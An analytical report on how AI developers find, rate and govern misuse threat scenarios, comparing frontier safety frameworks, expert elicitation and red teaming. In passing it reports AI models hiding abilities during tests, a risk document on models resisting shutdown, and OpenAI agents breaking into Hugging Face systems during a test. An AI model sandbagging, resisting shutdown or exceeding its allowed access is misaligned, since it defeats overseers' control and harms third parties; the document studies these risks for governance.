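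Thresholds for harm vary widely, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its other framework sets the threshold at $1 billion because that document follows legal requirements.

### Which risks qualify

OpenAI closely tracks a risk under its *Preparedness Framework* only if it meets all five of the company's criteria. The invented banking crisis is serious but could still fail to meet them. It is plausible, would cost $200 billion and would cause immediate harm. Whether it is net new is debatable, since people could spread rumours about banks in 2021, though not as cheaply. The main obstacle is measuring the risk. OpenAI would need a test whose results closely track the danger of a bank run, and a score for writing convincing messages would not measure how depositors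 would react.

The criterion is practical because a developer can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But it works against new scenarios, because nobody has built tests for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things".

OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria, and commits to developing threat models and tests for them. Four of the five categories mainly concern what a model might do on its own, such as hiding its abilities during a test. The fifth, nuclear and radiological weapons, is mainly about misuse. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A new kind of fraud or blackmail would have no obvious place on either list.

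Developers can also reach opposite decisions about the same danger. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it argued that the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It still banned political campaigning with its products and continued to investigate influence operations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants.

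OpenAI restored manipulation to its list in May 2026, but without the capability tiers it defines for its other three categories. It argues that monitoring after release suits risks such as influence operations better than testing before release. There is a good case for this, because a persuasive message can look much the same whether an honest campaigner or a propagandist asked for it. But monitoring can find a misuse only after it has begun.

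Developers also measure uplift from different starting points. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a leading specialist whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if the best AI models available were those of 2023. A later starting point makes a model's contribution look smaller, because the baseline already includes some help from AI.

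Anthropic has also changed how it defines its threshold for new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's position in April 2026, the threshold was then significant help towards damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough, but the model had to be able to stand in for the specialist from design to deployment. Reducing the required damage makes the threshold easier to reach, while requiring the model to replace the specialist makes it harder. An expert who had estimated when a model would reach the April threshold could not reuse that estimate for the July one.

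### Who proposes scenarios and who judges them

Meta has given one of the clearest descriptions of a search for new scenarios. Its earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, committed the company to periodic exercises in addition to its assessment of known risks. Experts would meet in workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new scenarios, and Meta would then design tests for whatever they found. This order is sensible because the search for threats determines what the company tests. But neither step includes time for experts to write down ideas alone before they meet, a practice that made groups more productive in the experiment by Girotra and colleagues.

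Microsoft's process more closely resembles SaferAI's decomposition. Microsoft's risk models are meant to prioritise scenarios and attackers, identify technical bottlenecks, and weigh severity and likelihood, and the company uses them to guide its red teaming. Microsoft also says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that in 2025 and 2026 it introduced threat modelling for AI agents and a programme on new risks from frontier AI.

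At OpenAI, staff develop a threat model for each category, using information from other teams and outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves it. OpenAI revisits scenarios when it plans a release. It identifies plausible ways the harm could occur, then matches each with safeguards and decides how to measure whether the safeguards work. This gives the company a regular chance to add scenarios, but only within the categories it already tracks.

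Anthropic publishes its conclusions in Risk Reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic said it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Salience is a poor guide to probability, but a company may still have good reasons to concentrate on a few risks, such as their severity.

The next report, from August, dealt with autonomous AI, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Cyberattacks were not a main subject, but Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) listed cyber operations first among the seven areas of misuse the company had stopped. Both choices can be right, since one list is about catastrophes and the other about observed cases. A developer would need both to cover frequent misuse as well as tail scenarios.

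The same policy contains two rules for choosing among threats from new weapons. Anthropic plans to protect against the "most likely vectors" and to identify the "most concerning" pathways, which it will describe to policymakers along with ideas for early detection. The two groups might not overlap much. A pathway with a 0.01% chance of killing ten million people is a hundred times less likely than one with a 1% chance of killing 10,000, but its expected toll is ten times higher (1,000 deaths compared with 100).

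### Estimates in words, tiers and surveys

Researchers could check these frameworks the way they checked the forecasts of the laboratory trial only if the developers also recorded precise probabilities. OpenAI estimates probabilities for three of the four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but does not state them there. The framework instead defines tiers of capability, such as being able to help a novice create a known threat. These tiers don't measure how many people would attempt the misuse or how often.

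Anthropic has often described risk in words rather than numbers. *CB Threat Models* quotes its assessment of catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) from very low to low. The change shows that Anthropic has become more worried, but its estimate could have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 0.1% to 5%. Two committee members could also choose the same word when their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

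Numerical risk estimates are not automatically better than verbal ones, and developers have acknowledged why. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, compares ways to decide when a model has become too dangerous. A threshold based on likelihood and severity measures risk most directly, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. One based on scenarios connects a model's abilities to real harm, but comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define. One based on computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough proxy for risk. These difficulties are a reason to publish a wide numerical range, because a single word would hide the uncertainty.

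Even a simple elicitation can go wrong in several ways. Anthropic surveyed its employees about their use of its models and relied on the answers in its February Risk Report as part of its argument about automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded response options. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

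The employees were describing tools they used at work. A panel on misuse would have to judge strangers' plans, so its answers would probably be less reliable. The review also shows why details of method matter, since an outsider can find a miscounted answer only by comparing the summary with the answers themselves.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice lets developers decide how many scenarios to write. It also lets them choose appropriate ways to gather information, and lists expert interviews and panels as options alongside methods such as literature reviews and market analyses.

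OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to summarise how it complies with the code, but the framework states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts. OpenAI evidently does not read the code as requiring a standing panel, let alone a Delphi study or any scoring of experts.

The rules may help more with record-keeping than with eliciting scenarios. Under its framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It also decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and reassesses the whole framework at least once a year. If the company wrote those conditions as observable events with dates, they could be used later to score its judgement. They would need to be as specific as "police in a named country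 report more than 1,000 cases by June", because a condition like "criminals become more capable" is too vague to score.

### When testing a model replaces looking for threats

Red teamers look for failures in a model. They might test whether it gives help that it should refuse, or whether it can perform one step of an attack. People who elicit scenarios look for threats in the world, asking who might want to cause harm, how they might do it, and what would stop them. The two tasks require different knowledge, so a skilled red teamer may know nothing about insurance fraud.

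Suppose that people will attempt 100 kinds of misuse with a model. The developer has 60 of them on its list, and its tests reveal 90% of the model's failures on those 60, so it finds 54. Perfect tests would raise the total only to 60, while adding 20 of the missing misuses to the list and using the same tests would raise it to 72. If the list already contained 95 of the 100, improving the tests would help more than extending the list. However, a developer can measure how well its tests work but has no direct way to count the misuses missing from its list.

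SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did the first kind of work for OpenAI in autumn 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the model's biological capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. With an outer layer of filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of harmful requests, though versions with the full safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported this weakness, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all the requests. The testing led to a fix before release, but the requests came from SecureBio's existing benchmark, so they tested how the model handled a danger people had already identified.

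The *Preparedness Framework*'s section on external participation describes three jobs that outsiders can do for OpenAI: test a model's capabilities, test its safeguards, or give an opinion on the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group receives. All three begin after OpenAI has decided which danger to assess. Outside experts also contribute to the threat models, but OpenAI explains that role in much less detail. Expert red teaming appears as a "deep dive", an additional check on whether a model has crossed a threshold that OpenAI has already set.

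One of OpenAI's newer tests, EUREKA-Bench, comes close to replacing scenarios with a measure of the model's abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate". The test therefore measures whether a model can invent new methods for tasks in computational biology, and it scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. But a high score would show only that the model might help with something unforeseen. A person would still need to think of what that might be before OpenAI could build a specific safeguard. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory.

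Red teaming may have received more attention because success is easier to define. Anthropic, for example, aims to make its internal red team better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The company can count the results because anyone can confirm a flaw by reproducing it. New misuse scenarios can't be confirmed that way, so a company that ran the same contest for scenarios would have to rely on judges or wait to see whether the scenarios happened.

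Developers recognise that testing is not enough on its own. In *From capability to responsibility* (2026), Microsoft argues that realistic testing needs to supplement technical benchmarks, and notes that governments increasingly combine technical tests with threat modelling. It also says these assessments work best when developers cooperate with organisations that track threats to national security. Such organisations can supply information about attackers that no experiment on a model could reveal.

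### Seven tests of the process

Research on groups and forecasts suggests that seven features make an elicitation more reliable or easier to check. The table shows which of these OpenAI describes in its two frameworks. "Not disclosed" means that OpenAI doesn't describe the practice there, though it may follow it privately. "Not done" means that OpenAI describes doing something else.

| Test | Result | Evidence |
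|---|---|---|
| Do experts generate scenarios privately before discussing them? | Not disclosed | OpenAI names the kinds of experts it consults, but not how it questions them |
| Is generating scenarios separate from rating them? | Partly done | Staff develop the threat models and the Safety Advisory Group approves them |
| Do estimates include probabilities with ranges? | Partly done for three categories, with ranges not disclosed; not done for manipulation | OpenAI estimates probability for the three and is still developing an approach for manipulation |
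| Does the company score its experts' accuracy? | Not disclosed | OpenAI seeks deep expertise in the relevant field but does not mention past accuracy |
| Is there a declared rule for pooling judgements? | Not disclosed for scenarios; not done for capability thresholds | OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" |
| Does the process preserve dissent? | Not disclosed | OpenAI records the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, without saying how it treats experts' disagreements |
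| Does the company compare its estimates with later events? | Partly done | It reviews incidents and its framework, but does not mention scoring earlier estimates |

Approval by a separate group is somewhat useful because the people who wrote a threat model do not have the last word on it. However, the advisory group receives a finished model for a category, so it might never learn about an unusual scenario that staff dropped while writing the model.

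A committee using holistic judgement can also notice that a test was badly designed or that two results measure the same thing, which a fixed formula would miss. But members can influence one another, and the final decision may not show how much they disagreed. Suppose seven members privately put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%. The median is 10% and the mean is 27%, so a company that wanted to act at 25% would act if it used the mean but not if it used the median. If the group doesn't declare its rule in advance, it can choose whichever one gives the answer it prefers.

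OpenAI has a policy that partly protects against this. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In practice, this gives worried members more influence. But the policy applies only to capabilities that OpenAI already measures, so it would not help with a scenario that has no threshold.

The other developers offer examples of some of the seven practices. Microsoft includes likelihood in its risk models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. Publishing a review beside the conclusion can preserve dissent, although a model trained by the company is not an independent critic. The same chapter argues for the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". That claim concerns misaligned AI, not misuse, but stating it openly lets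 readers challenge it.

On the last test, developers have better data than anyone else. Anthropic already uses the misuse it discovers to strengthen its safeguards. Comparing those cases with an earlier list of predictions would also show how well the people who made the list had predicted misuse. A company can't learn which of its experts were right just by fixing the misuse it finds.

Scoring experts would not require new technology either. Turner describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked its model for the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. OpenAI could use the same items as seed questions for the biologists who advise it. They would test biological judgement but not knowledge of terrorists or criminals, so they would cover only part of what an adviser has to estimate.

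### What outside reviewers have found

Several reviewers have criticised how much developers rely on their own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, judged the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement overall, but found its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited. Google DeepMind (2025) had promised "systematic risk identification" and explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable. Both are worthwhile aims, but outsiders cannot judge whether a search was systematic without seeing the method.

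*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, but noted that they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

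Reviewers who grade frameworks can check whether a framework includes a process for finding unknown risks, but they can't tell from the document whether the process finds any. A company with an elaborate procedure and unimaginative experts might get a better grade than one with a short policy and an inventive team. Reviewers would learn more from a list of the scenarios each company had added in the past year, even if it gave only broad headings.

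Anthropic reported in August that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million. The disclosure does not show that any contractor misused a model. A team that considers only outside attackers may miss this kind of gap, but a grid of actors and safeguards can reveal it because somebody has to fill in the cell for contractors.

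OpenAI had a comparable experience in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Before that, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored all runs in which models could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced much wider monitoring and admitted that it needed an approach beyond the *Preparedness Framework*. No person intended the break-in, so it was not misuse, but it shows how an organisation can rank dangers and discover only afterwards that the ranking left too much uncovered. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a new framework for its training practices as still in progress.

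### Secrecy, speed and a shortage of experts

Developers have a strong reason not to publish everything. A detailed scenario that is both new and likely could give criminals an idea, and a description of what the company does not yet guard against would help them even more. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten or redact its disclosures for safety reasons and to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic also redacts parts of its Risk Reports.

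A company can keep its scenarios secret and still disclose its method. For example, it could report that 14 experts rated 200 scenarios, that it took the mean of their estimates, and that three scenarios stayed on the list because of a single expert. This would give attackers little help, though it might embarrass the company if, for instance, it had consulted only three experts. In very small fields, however, even the experts' names or specialities could hint at what the company fears.

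Speed is a more serious constraint. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on "expert assessments" and tests from the previous few days. Waiting two months for a Delphi panel would have been irresponsible. SecureBio also had to work quickly on GPT-6.2 Astra. It delivered preliminary findings four days after receiving access and its final report after 18 days, four days before the public release.

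However, the two tasks don't have to run on the same schedule. A tester needs the new model, while a panel that considers what criminals want and how they work can meet before the model exists. Much of what the panel learns will still apply to the next model, but a new capability can make attacks possible that nobody had reason to consider before. The panel would then have to meet again at short notice, or the company would have to rely on whoever was available.

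The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to overcome. In setting its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic assumes that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the necessary skills. Many of them will be busy, bound by secrecy or unwilling to advise an AI company. Even in cybersecurity, which has far more specialists, SaferAI's panel had only nine members. A company with four suitable advisers can't expect stable performance weights from ten seed questions, and anonymity does little when the advisers already know each other's opinions. The company can still ask each adviser to write down scenarios and estimates before they talk, and keep those records. This matters because if one adviser then defers to the others, the panel would otherwise lose a quarter of its independent judgements.
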